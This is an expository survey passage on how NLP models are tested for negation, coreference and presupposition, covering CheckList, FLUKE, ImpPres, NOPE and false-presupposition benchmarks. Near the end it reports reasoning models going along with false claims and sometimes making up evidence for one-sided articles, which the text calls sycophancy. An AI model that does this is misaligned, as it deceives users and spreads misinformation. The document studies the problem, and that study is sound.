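Most of the negation and coreference tests are Minimum Functionality Tests, which need many sentences with known answers. Testers can generate these from a template, as in the following test of negation:

1. Start with a sentence such as "I didn't love the food" and replace three parts of it with slots, to get "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}."
2. Write a list of words for each slot. A short version might have "didn't" and "can't say I" for the first, "love" and "like" for the second, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the third.
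3. Combine every entry in each list with every entry in the others. These lists give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, and lists of ten entries would give 1,000.
4. Give all the sentences the same expected label, here "negative".
5. Run the program on the sentences and calculate its failure rate, the share that it labels incorrectly.

Google's program had a failure rate of 76.4% on this test. Ribeiro and colleagues used longer lists than the ones above. In their code repository, *CheckList*, the sentiment sentences are in a file named "tests_n500", which suggests a sample of 500 sentences per test. If so, Google's program got 382 wrong.

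The CheckList software also helps testers extend their word lists. Given "I really ___ the flight", it uses RoBERTa to suggest words such as "enjoyed", "liked" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive, negative and neutral.

### Sentiment analysis

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning them on SST-2, a set of film reviews. The table gives failure rates in per cent. The first row, which has no negation, is for comparison.

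| Example | Expected label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company is Australian. | neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| The food is not poor. | positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| This aircraft is not private. | neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
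| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

The commercial programs did worst when other words separated the negation from the word it applied to, or when the negation came at the end of the sentence. RoBERTa did much better than BERT on these sentences, although both had similar accuracy on the SST-2 reviews (94.8% and 92.7%).

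BERT and RoBERTa were at a disadvantage on neutral sentences because SST-2 has only two labels, positive and negative. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the model gave "positive" a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Nothing in the models' training encouraged such a prediction for a sentence like "The company is Australian", and they failed on most neutral sentences even without a "not". Their results on "This aircraft is not private" are therefore almost no evidence of how well they handle negation.

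The same rule made other rows easier. Where the expected label was "positive or neutral", a model passed if it gave "positive" a probability above 1/3, so a model that called every sentence positive would never fail. RoBERTa did not do this, since it correctly labelled about 70% of the sentences in the last row as negative.

BERT and RoBERTa correctly labelled 91.5% and 93.9% of the SST-2 validation reviews that contained a negation. A film review usually has other words that show the writer's opinion, so a model may label it correctly without interpreting "not". The template sentences contain few such clues.

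### Duplicate questions and reading comprehension

In the second task, a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. BERT and RoBERTa were right about 91% of the time on the standard dataset, more often than people. But on pairs such as "If Joshua and Chloe were alone, do you think he would reject her?" and the same question with "she would reject him", BERT failed 79.0% of the time and RoBERTa 96.6%. In another test, one question was about Lindsey's family and the other about "his family", meaning her husband's. BERT failed 99.6% of these pairs and RoBERTa 100%.

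The right answer to both pronoun tests is always "not duplicates". A model that called any two similarly worded questions duplicates would fail nearly every example, so the results do not show whether it could link "he" to Joshua in a different task. Reading comprehension questions test this more directly, because the model has to name the person. Ribeiro and colleagues gave these to a large BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model scored 93.2 on SQuAD for word overlap with the correct answers.

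| Text | Question | Correct answer | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is. | Who is a writer? | Rebecca | 67.5 |
| Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. | Who is not an actor? | Aaron | 100 |
| Melissa and Antonio are friends. He is a journalist, and she is an adviser. | Who is a journalist? | Antonio | 100 |
| Kimberly and Jennifer are friends. The former is a teacher. | Who is a teacher? | Kimberly | 100 |

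Guessing between the two names would have produced some right answers, so BERT was probably following a consistent but wrong rule. These sentences require much less knowledge than Winograd schemas, since the gender of the names is enough to show who each pronoun refers to.

The choice of words in a template can also change the result. For texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", BERT wrongly named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. With the names swapped, it failed only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the two failure rates were 4.0% and 60.5%, respectively. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of doctor sentence would have a failure rate of about 46%, which would hide BERT's reliance on a stereotype.

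### User studies

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether CheckList helps other people find errors. They first spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment program, which already had its own tests for negation. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20, including one for implied negation, as in "I wish it was good". The team reported many previously unknown bugs and said it would adopt the method. But the study had no comparison group, and Ribeiro, who works for Microsoft, helped write the test code along with his colleagues.

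The second study was a controlled experiment. Eighteen people with experience in language processing had two hours to test BERT on duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received short descriptions of the capabilities, and six received both the descriptions and the template software. The table gives averages per person. A serious bug is one that the participant rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity.

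| | Unaided | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list of capabilities. Participants who used templates created about forty times as many examples per test but found only a slightly higher number of serious bugs, and with six people in each group that difference could be due to chance. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they had found, but another person's ratings gave nearly identical overall results.

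The unaided participants wrote no tests of negation or coreference, which suggests that people tend to overlook a phenomenon unless prompted to think of it. Ribeiro and colleagues describe CheckList's list as a starting point. It omits presupposition, ellipsis and metonymy, so someone who treats it as complete could miss them. It also has no row for monotonicity, though the reading comprehension tests include upward inferences such as "if Isabella bought a hamster, she bought an animal". BERT failed 26.2% of the tests of this kind.

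### Errors in the expected labels

If a template has the wrong expected label, so does every sentence it generates. The examples in the original CheckList paper suggest that templates can be wrong even when people have written or checked them, but *Multilingual CheckList* (2022), which extends the method to other languages, assumes that such templates are always correct.

In the sentiment results, the printed label for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." is "negative", which is wrong. This is probably a misprint, because BERT and RoBERTa failed fewer than 4% of the examples in that test.

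A similar mistake in the duplicate question results could matter more. According to the test's description, becoming "a positive person" and becoming a person "who is not negative" should count as duplicates, but the symbol beside the example means "not duplicates". BERT failed this test 81.6% of the time and RoBERTa 88.6%. If the test used the label in the description, the models failed to recognise a simple equivalence. If it used the printed symbol, most of their supposed errors were reasonable answers.

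Other labels depend on assumptions about names. In one reading comprehension example, Victoria and Alex are friends and "her mom is an agent". The expected answer is that the agent is Victoria's mother, but Alex can also be a woman's name. But ambiguous names can't explain a failure rate of 100%, because other examples in the test use clearer names.

### How much evidence a template provides

The commercial programs correctly labelled "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this doesn't make them fair. Failure rates are also hard to interpret, because sentences from one template are so alike that a model which mishandles "I didn't love the food" will probably mishandle "I didn't love the service" too.

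Statisticians correct for such similarity with the design effect (DEFF), which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to prompts made from templates:

DEFF = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

*n*ₑ = *n* / DEFF

Here *n* is the total number of sentences and *m* is the number from each template. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if results from the same template are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The effective sample size, *n*ₑ, is the number of independent sentences that would provide as much information.

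If 500 sentences come from one template and *ρ* is only 0.1, the design effect is 50.9, so they give about as much information as 10 independent sentences. For a failure rate of 76.4%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 4 percentage points to roughly 27. Five templates with 100 sentences each would give about as much information as 46 independent sentences, so adding templates helps much more than adding words to the lists.

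If a test uses several templates, a tester can calculate clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related questions. These standard errors become unreliable in small tests. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups of related questions gave accurate margins of error at all sample sizes.

Test results can depend heavily on the choice of templates. Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, asked five people to independently write templates for testing a program that detects offensive content. All five followed the same guidelines, and each wrote 18 to 25 templates, which generated tens of thousands of sentences. The program's failure rate ranged from 20% to 38%, depending on who had written the templates. With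 so many sentences, sampling error would be well under one percentage point, too small to explain this range.

Differences in the mix of capabilities can't fully explain that range. On negation alone, the program failed 2.6% of one person's sentences, 18.3% of another's and between 32% and 46% of a third's, depending on the type of negation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates* (2024) also found that results varied between templates in nearly every test. A CheckList failure rate is therefore best read as a result for particular templates, not as a measure of how well a model handles negation in general.

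Bhatt and colleagues also tried to repair the program by adding some of the generated sentences to its training data. After training on sentences from the first person's templates, its failure rate on unused sentences from the same templates fell from 38% to 4%. On the other four people's sentences, the rate fell by 7 to 23 percentage points. The improvement extended beyond the original templates, but retesting with those templates alone would have greatly exaggerated it. The program's score on a standard test set of 10,000 examples hardly changed.

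### HateCheck and AdaTest

Writing good templates takes time. The people in Bhatt's study wrote five to seven an hour and needed between half a day and two days for a full set. Some later researchers have dealt with this by concentrating on one task, and others by having language models write the examples.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to test hate speech detectors. They used earlier research and interviews with civil society organisations to choose 29 functions that a detector should perform, and had annotators check the test cases. The tests revealed serious weaknesses in research models and in two commercial ones.

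HateCheck includes non-hateful examples that share words with hateful ones, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. A simple contrast is "I hate women" and "I hate pizza". All examples within one test have the same correct label, so, as with minimal pairs, a good result on one test means little without the result on the contrasting test.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use for themselves, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

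AdaTest uses a language model to write the tests. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, describe it as a repeated cycle:

1. A language model, originally GPT-3, proposes new tests.
2. The user rejects bad ones, organises the rest and steers the model towards more useful proposals.
3. Once they have found enough bugs, the user fixes them, for instance by fine-tuning the program on the tests it failed.
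4. The user starts testing again.

In experiments on eight tasks, AdaTest made people five to ten times more effective at finding bugs than existing methods did. Ribeiro and Lundberg also report that users could fix bugs without introducing new ones. The fresh tests in each cycle matter because Bhatt's program did much better on familiar templates than on new ones. But AdaTest searches for failures, so a program's failure rate on its tests doesn't indicate how often the program fails in ordinary use.

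### FLUKE

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) criticise CheckList because developers have to design their own tests and its templates produce little variety. FLUKE instead makes 17 kinds of small edit to examples from existing datasets. These include changes to spelling, dialect, negation, and active and passive voice.

For four classification tasks, they prepared the examples as follows:

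1. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o edit each text, for example by changing "They were afraid of the robots" to "They were seldom afraid of the robots".
2. They discarded edits that changed more of the text than necessary.
3. Paid online workers checked that the rest were fluent and contained the intended change. For negation, 73% passed.
4. Other workers chose the correct label without seeing the original one, and the researchers dropped examples that the workers found ambiguous.

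This left about 100 examples for each kind of edit in each task. For two further tasks, solving arithmetic problems and following instructions, the researchers checked the edits themselves.

They measured how often an edit changed whether a model was right:

*U* = (100 / *N*) Σ |*mᵢ* − *oᵢ*|

For most tasks, *oᵢ* is 1 if the model was right about the original version of example *i* and 0 if it was wrong, and *mᵢ* is the same for the edited version. *N* is the number of examples. The score counts improvements as well as new errors. If editing 100 examples turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the model's accuracy stays the same but *U* is 20. A model that was wrong every time would score 0, so a low *U* is good only if accuracy is high.

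The table gives *U* for negation and the average for all edits. The first two columns of figures are averages over all the models, eight on the classification tasks and five on the other two. GPT-5 was the newest model tested.

| Task | Negation, all models | All edits, all models | Negation, GPT-5 | All edits, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting contradictions in a dialogue | 30.0 | 7.8 | 25.0 | 8.4 |
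| Coreference | 24.4 | 11.1 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| Following instructions | 23.2 | 10.5 | 23.0 | 8.8 |
| Arithmetic problems | 12.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| Finding names of people, places and other entities | 7.4 | 8.4 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

Negation also strongly affected results on the sixth task, sentiment analysis. In coreference, changing a sentence from active to passive disrupted results even more on average (26.2), but less for GPT-5 (9.5).

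In one arithmetic problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls. A third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a sports team, and the question is how many students are not. The answer is 17. GPT-4o inserted "not", so that a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on the team, which changed the answer to 7. Otmakhova and colleagues attribute the models' errors on such problems to memorisation of the originals. But a model that overlooked "not" would make the same errors, so *U* can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

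Negation is also harder to compare with the other edits than it appears from the table. A spelling mistake leaves the right answer unchanged, so a model that ignores it passes. Adding a negation changed the right answer in 49% of the coreference examples and 41% of the dialogues, and in those cases the model had to change its answer too. The correct labels were also less certain. Agreement between the workers was 0.57 for negated coreference examples and 0.39 for negated dialogues, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings.

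Otmakhova and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were not always more robust. DeepSeek R1 averaged 13.0 at finding names, compared with 6.4 to 7.5 for the three large models without extended reasoning. But the researchers ran DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with a setting that makes answers vary between runs, and the other models with a setting that minimizes this variation. So some of the reasoning models' changes might have occurred even if the text had stayed the same.

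Larger models handled superficial edits better. On the arithmetic problems, the score for spelling changes fell from 10 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 2 for both the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. The scores for negation were 22, 17 and 18 in order of model size, and with 100 examples per edit, the last two differ by a single answer.

GPT-4o edited the examples and was also one of the models tested, which might have given it an advantage. Otmakhova and colleagues found no clear relation between how well it made a type of edit and how well it handled that edit in a task. For example, it was good at rewriting sentences in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, but the change to Singlish affected whether its answer was correct in 24.5% of the coreference examples.

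## Presupposition: what a sentence takes for granted, 2020 onwards

CheckList's suggested capabilities did not include presupposition, but a group of linguists and computer scientists published a large test of it the same year. Like most later tests, this test relied on projection, which means that a sentence's presupposition survives when the sentence is denied, turned into a question or changed in similar ways.

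### Triggers, projection and accommodation

In "Ann stopped smoking", the trigger "stopped" presupposes that Ann used to smoke, and the sentence asserts that she doesn't smoke now. Changing the sentence affects only the assertion.

| Sentence | Did Ann use to smoke? | Does she smoke now? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stopped smoking. | yes | no |
| Ann didn't stop smoking. | yes | yes |
| Did Ann stop smoking? | yes | unknown |
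| If Ann stopped smoking, her doctor will be pleased. | yes | unknown |
| Ann might have stopped smoking. | yes | unknown |

The presupposition projects in all four altered sentences. Ordinary entailments don't project. "Ann bought a red car" entails that she bought a car, but "Did Ann buy a red car?" does not.

Listeners usually accept a presupposition that is new to them, such as that Ann once smoked, without comment, which linguists call accommodation. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who learns that Sweden has a king by hearing that the King of Sweden wears glasses. A model taking an NLI test has to accommodate too, because the premise comes without background. The expected label for a presupposition is therefore "entailment", although linguists distinguish presupposition from entailment.

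### ImpPres

Jeretič and colleagues used templates to generate ImpPres, a set of about 25,500 sentence pairs. Some pairs test implicatures, which are things a speaker suggests without stating, such as "not all" when the speaker says "some". The presupposition part has eight datasets, one for each kind of trigger, and each dataset contains 100 groups of 19 pairs.

One group is based on "Jo's cat yawned", which presupposes that Jo has a cat. The premise comes in five versions: the plain sentence, a denial, a question, a conditional and a sentence with "It's possible that". Each version has three hypotheses:

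- "Jo has a cat" (entailment)
- "Jo doesn't have a cat" (contradiction)
- "Amy has a cat" (neutral)

The other four pairs are controls. They combine each altered premise with the hypothesis "Jo's cat yawned", which the denial contradicts and the other three premises leave open. Without these controls, a model that overlooked the negation could appear to understand projection, because it would read "Jo's cat didn't yawn" as "Jo's cat yawned" and correctly conclude that Jo has a cat. The researchers therefore counted a projection result only if the model passed the matching control and also drew the inference from the plain sentence.

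The ImpPres study tested a large BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, which contains hardly any inferences based on presupposition. Three experts examined 200 MultiNLI pairs. At least two of them agreed on a presupposition in only eight pairs, and only one of those eight involved a type of presupposition covered by ImpPres. Pretraining therefore probably contributed a lot to BERT's successes.

BERT passed every negation control and most of the other controls. On plain sentences, its results depended heavily on the trigger. It always inferred that Jo has a cat from "Jo's cat", that someone left from "It is that doctor who left", and that Bob ran from "Bob only ran". But it almost never accepted a presupposition about number, such as the inference from "Both flowers that bloomed died" to "There are exactly two flowers that bloomed". The word "exactly" may partly explain this, because it may appear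 mainly in neutral hypotheses in MultiNLI.

Among the results that counted, BERT recognised at least 80% of the projected presuppositions. A much simpler model that ignored word order recognised at least 90%, although it did so badly on the controls that most of its answers didn't count. A model may only need to detect the trigger, since a trigger usually carries the same presupposition wherever it appears in a sentence. No model reliably beat chance on projection items with neutral hypotheses, such as "Amy has a cat", so BERT may have been matching words more loosely than its other scores suggest.

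ImpPres takes its labels from linguistic theory. In *PROPRES*, Asami and Sugawara (2023) showed 900 ImpPres pairs to online workers, who usually agreed with the labels. For plain sentences with verbs of change, however, such as "Omar is hiding Ben", they gave the expected answer only 66.3% of the time. The sentence is supposed to presuppose that Ben was out in the open before, but he could already have been somewhere less visible, so a model that rejects this inference is arguably not wrong.

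### Natural sentences and human judgments

For *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) collected 1,279 passages containing presupposition triggers from a corpus of American English, keeping the two sentences before each trigger sentence as context. They wrote out what each trigger sentence presupposed and made a second version of it by adding or removing a negation. Five people then rated how likely the presupposition was to be true, from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted the ratings into NLI labels.

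The table shows how often people accepted the presupposition of the plain sentence but not of the negated one.

| Trigger type | Example | Lost under negation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal adverbs | before | 2.4 |
| Numeric determiners | both | 2.5 |
| Comparatives | a bigger problem than | 5.4 |
| Implicatives | managed to | 7.1 |
| Clefts | it is the horse racing that | 9.7 |
| Aspectual verbs | began | 11.5 |
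| Embedded questions | see how | 12.6 |
| Verbs with "re-" | reconnects | 16.6 |
| Change of state | snapped into focus | 21.0 |
| Verbs that introduce a clause | realize, say | 62.7 |

The last figure is high partly because the group includes verbs such as "say" and "think", which don't normally presuppose anything about the clause that follows. But the others vary too. Linguists describe "both" as a hard trigger because its presupposition has to hold for the sentence to make sense, so "There are three apples and both of them are green" is odd. With soft triggers, such as "finished", context can cancel the presupposition. People inferred from "Brother S burst into tears" that he hadn't been crying before, but were less sure when he "didn't burst into tears", perhaps because he could already have been crying quietly.

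Parrish and colleagues tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a newer model of the same general type, after fine-tuning them on several NLI datasets. Both models labelled about 89% of the negated sentences correctly when the presupposition survived negation, but only about 32% when negation removed it. They seem to have learned that presuppositions usually survive negation without learning the exceptions, though they may also have overlooked some of the negations.

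Word overlap explains only a little of the models' success. In 200 adversarial examples, the researchers slightly changed the hypothesis so that it no longer followed, for instance from "There are two sides of town" to "There are three sides of town". The models' accuracy fell, but not by much.

*NOPE* covers only negation. Asami and Sugawara put six more types of trigger in plain sentences and in four environments (negation, questions, conditionals and "might"), producing 12,000 pairs. They collected human labels for 600 of the main pairs, usually more than 50 per pair. Some presuppositions projected almost every time and others only about half the time. The table shows some of the weaker cases, with the percentage of answers that treated the presupposition as surviving.

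| Premise | Presupposition | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man did not shed tears again. | He had shed tears before. | 75.8 | 95 |
| The man did not hurt others seriously. | He hurt others. | 58.3 | 8.5 |
| If the man had hurt others seriously, … | He hurt others. | 62.0 | 14 |
| Did the man hurt others seriously? | He hurt others. | 66.6 | – |
| Tom might sing after reading. | Tom read. | 54.7 | – |

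The sentence with "again" can mean either that the man had cried before but didn't this time, or that he once again managed not to cry. For the sentences with "seriously", the answer depends on stress, which is missing from written text. "Did the man hurt others SERIOUSLY?" suggests that he hurt them somehow, while "Did the MAN hurt others seriously?" leaves open whether he did.

DeBERTa has no scores for questions or "might" because it failed too many of the controls. For example, it labelled 97.1% of the question controls with "not" in the hypothesis as contradictions, apparently because of that word alone. People gave the expected answer to only about half of the question and "might" controls, so these were not a reliable test for them either.

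DeBERTa's 8.5% means that the model almost always chose a reading that a large minority of people also chose. It isn't an accuracy score, because people disagreed about these sentences. The model's mistake, if it made one, was to choose the same reading so consistently despite that disagreement.

### Premises inside longer sentences

Prompted models had trouble with a simpler task. In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty took easy entailments and put the premise inside a longer sentence. For example, "Crown Princess Mary of Denmark has given birth to a healthy baby boy" entails that someone has given birth to a healthy baby boy. This still follows if the premise begins with "We are happy that", a presupposition trigger, but not if it begins with "I hope", because "hope" is non-factive, meaning that what follows it may be false.

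For a human baseline, the researchers had three people label 100 examples of each of 11 types, which also included monotonicity inferences. Their majority answer was right 97.55% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the "someone" items.

| Premise | Correct label | People | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | entailment | 100 | 53 | 100 | 31 |
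| After a presupposition trigger | entailment | 100 | 72 | 100 | 32 |
| After a non-factive expression | neutral | 100 | 40 | 3 | 65 |

ChatGPT answered "entailment" more often after either kind of opening than for the premise alone, so the trigger raised its score without improving its judgment. This June 2023 version of GPT-4 made almost no distinction between being happy about a birth and hoping for one. Llama 2's 65% is misleading because the model had already chosen "neutral" for 61% of the premises alone. Adding the opening changed the correct label but barely changed the model's answers.

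The models also tended to ignore words such as "allegedly". GPT-4 correctly answered "neutral" for only 38% of premises like "These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home". When a trigger such as "The owner was aware that" came first, its score fell to 30%. Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step reversed its bias by making it predict fewer entailments after both triggers and non-factives.

These models are now old, but the performance of newer small models also appears to depend on how much they have been trained on the task. Wörgötter, Lai and Schuster (2026), in *There is No Spoon*, tested existential presupposition, the assumption that the things a sentence refers to exist. For instance, "Neo bends the spoon" presupposes that there is a spoon. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B showed some sensitivity to these presuppositions in every setting. Versions fine-tuned on NLI were the most consistent,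 while the instruction-tuned versions often relied on surface cues and changed their answers with the prompt. Poor results from a prompted model may therefore partly reflect a lack of training on NLI.

### The proviso problem

In the sentence "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife", the trigger "his wife" is in the second half of a conditional. Several leading theories predict only a weak presupposition, that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets. But most people infer that he has a wife whatever he thinks of sonnets. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem and have not agreed on a solution after decades of work.

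The weak presupposition is more natural in other sentences. Someone who hears "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" may conclude only that John has a wetsuit if he dives. Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, describe an explanation based on two probabilities:

*P*(*p* | *c*) and *P*(*p* | *A*, *c*)

Here *p* is the presupposition, *A* is the "if" clause and *c* is the listener's background knowledge. If *A* makes *p* much more likely, the listener tends to accept *p* only on the condition that *A* is true. Otherwise, the listener accepts *p* outright. Being a diver makes it much more likely that John owns a wetsuit, but hating sonnets has no obvious bearing on whether Theo is married.

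In *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) turned the problem into an NLI test. They started with 900 conditionals and gave each premise-hypothesis pair two labels, "entailment" based on human judgment and "neutral" based on theory. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, already fine-tuned on MultiNLI, matched the human label every time.

A model that always answered "entailment" would have got the same scores. The more informative test changed the trigger phrase so that the inference failed. "If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" supports the hypothesis that Matt has a wetsuit, but "he'll bring his garment" doesn't. The models correctly answered "neutral" in only 24% to 52% of these altered examples. A single annotator checked the labels, but the difference in meaning is too clear for disagreement over labels to explain most of the errors.

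Extra training on conditionals caused new errors. In one group of examples, the researchers changed only irrelevant words in the "if" clause of sentences such as "If Sarah attends the conference, she'll never watch Star Wars again". RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Llama 3.2 1B were right on more than 80% of these before the training, but afterwards RoBERTa and DeBERTa were right on less than 15% and Llama on 47%. The training data probably contained a misleading association between certain "if" clauses and the label "neutral".

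When a model's answer matches the human label instead of the theoretical one, neither the theory nor the model is necessarily wrong. Some theorists hold that the sentence itself requires only the weak presupposition and that listeners then strengthen it. On that view, "neutral" describes what the sentence guarantees, and "entailment" what a listener concludes. A test has to specify which of these its labels represent before an answer can be counted as wrong.

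The same difficulty affects the comparison with human ratings in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*. In that study, 120 people and four models read 90 conditionals and rated, from 0 to 7, how likely each presupposition was to be true. People gave lower ratings when the "if" clause was irrelevant to the presupposition. GPT-5 gave higher ones, averaging 6.53 for irrelevant clauses and 5.83 for relevant ones. Its ratings did not correlate significantly with people's, while those of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B correlated weakly (0.25, or 0.38 when each item included a line of context).

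GPT-5 gave a 6 both to the scuba diver's wetsuit and to the one in "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit". Azin and colleagues see this as a sign that the model relied on the possessive pronoun and ignored relevance. But by the explanation they describe, an irrelevant "if" clause should make a listener accept the presupposition outright. The sentence about Sara is strange, but the speaker does seem to assume she has a wetsuit. The participants may have been rating how likely a coffee drinker is to own one. GPT-5's answers differ from the participants' but are defensible as judgments about what the speaker takes for granted.

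The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4 grade the models' explanations against a checklist drawn from linguistic theory. With context, GPT-5's explanations met 63% of the criteria and Qwen's met 39%, even though Qwen's ratings were more human-like. Qwen may have arrived at its ratings through superficial associations, or GPT-5 may just be better at explaining its ratings.

### Questions with false presuppositions

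Presupposition has practical consequences when a user's question assumes something false. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, use the example "How old is the current king of France?" To answer well, a model must:

1. Notice that the question assumes that France has a king.
2. Recognise that the assumption is false.
3. Decide to challenge it instead of supplying an age.
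4. Explain the correction, for example by replying that France has no king.

An NLI test of projection checks only whether a model can identify the assumption. These questions also test whether the model has the relevant facts and will contradict the user.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods for handling such questions on four datasets. (QA)² contains real search queries, and CREPE contains questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Syn-QA² pairs artificial questions, one with a true presupposition and one with a false one. Cancer-Myth has questions about cancer that a language model wrote and experts checked.

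Many methods extract a question's presuppositions, check each one and then answer. They catch more false presuppositions than a model that answers the question directly, but they also reject more true ones. To find out why, Wang and colleagues gave models presuppositions as separate statements and asked whether each was true. The table gives the percentage that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the newest large model in the study, judged correctly.

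| Dataset and setting | False presuppositions | True presuppositions |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth, no sources | 93 | 33 |
| Cancer-Myth, web search | 96 | 31 |
| Syn-QA², no sources | 92 | 74 |
| Syn-QA², web search | 94 | 76 |

On Cancer-Myth, Gemini misclassified about two-thirds of the true presuppositions as false. A program that rejected every presupposition would score 100% in the first column, so a high score there is weak evidence by itself that a model can tell true presuppositions from false ones.

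The cost of rejecting true presuppositions depends on how common false ones are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false presupposition in about 13%, compared with 25% in CREPE. They then combined each method's average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for questions with false (*V*ꜰ) and true (*V*ᴛ) presuppositions:

*V* = 0.13*V*ꜰ + 0.87*V*ᴛ

Suppose that a method that readily challenges presuppositions scores 5 on false ones and 3 on true ones, and a method that usually accepts them scores 2 and 5. The first gets 3.26 overall and the second 4.61. In the actual experiments, simply answering the question also scored best on this measure. However, false presuppositions could be more common in fields such as medicine, and the formula treats an unnecessary correction as just as harmful as leaving a cancer myth uncorrected.

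Extended reasoning helps somewhat. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests with five levels of assumption, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with evidence. The table gives the percentage of responses that disputed a false claim or agreed with a true one, averaged over the five levels.

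| Model | False claims, little or no reasoning | False claims, with reasoning | True claims, little or no reasoning | True claims, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7 | 67.2 | 76.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 73.7 | 87.2 | 86.2 |

Reasoning made Qwen more critical of both true and false claims, which fits the pattern Wang and colleagues found. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both kinds of claim, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

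Across all the reasoning models, 26% to 42% of responses failed to challenge a false claim, rising to 37% to 70% when the prompt assumed the claim most strongly. But a model that writes a one-sided article on request may have detected that the claim is false and followed the instruction anyway. Sathyanathan and colleagues examined 240 responses in which two models supported false claims. In 57% of them, the models had expressed uncertainty in their reasoning. In about 12%, they made up evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article. These errors reflect sycophancy more than a failure to understand presupposition.

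Other researchers have varied the kind of assumption. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) uses false presuppositions about politicians to study the effects of the trigger, the surrounding construction and the probability of the scenario. *XYBench* (2026) tests models on mistaken assumptions about how to solve a problem. A fact-checker would miss these assumptions because the user has made no false statement.

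### Models as judges and as speakers

Wang and colleagues and Sathyanathan and colleagues both used language models to grade the responses, which raises the question of whether a model can recognise a good correction. Sieker and Zarrieß compared how well models reject false presuppositions with how well they judge answers to them, using German questions and statements about politics. On one dataset, Mistral 7B rejected the false presupposition in only 2% of its own answers but correctly judged more than 30% of the answers it was shown. GPT-4o did about equally well at answering and judging on that dataset, and was better at judging on the other dataset.

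Judging was easier in one important respect, because the prompt told the judge what the false presupposition was, while the speaker had to find it unaided. A judge could also get some answers right by guessing among three labels, so Mistral's 30% is little evidence of skill.

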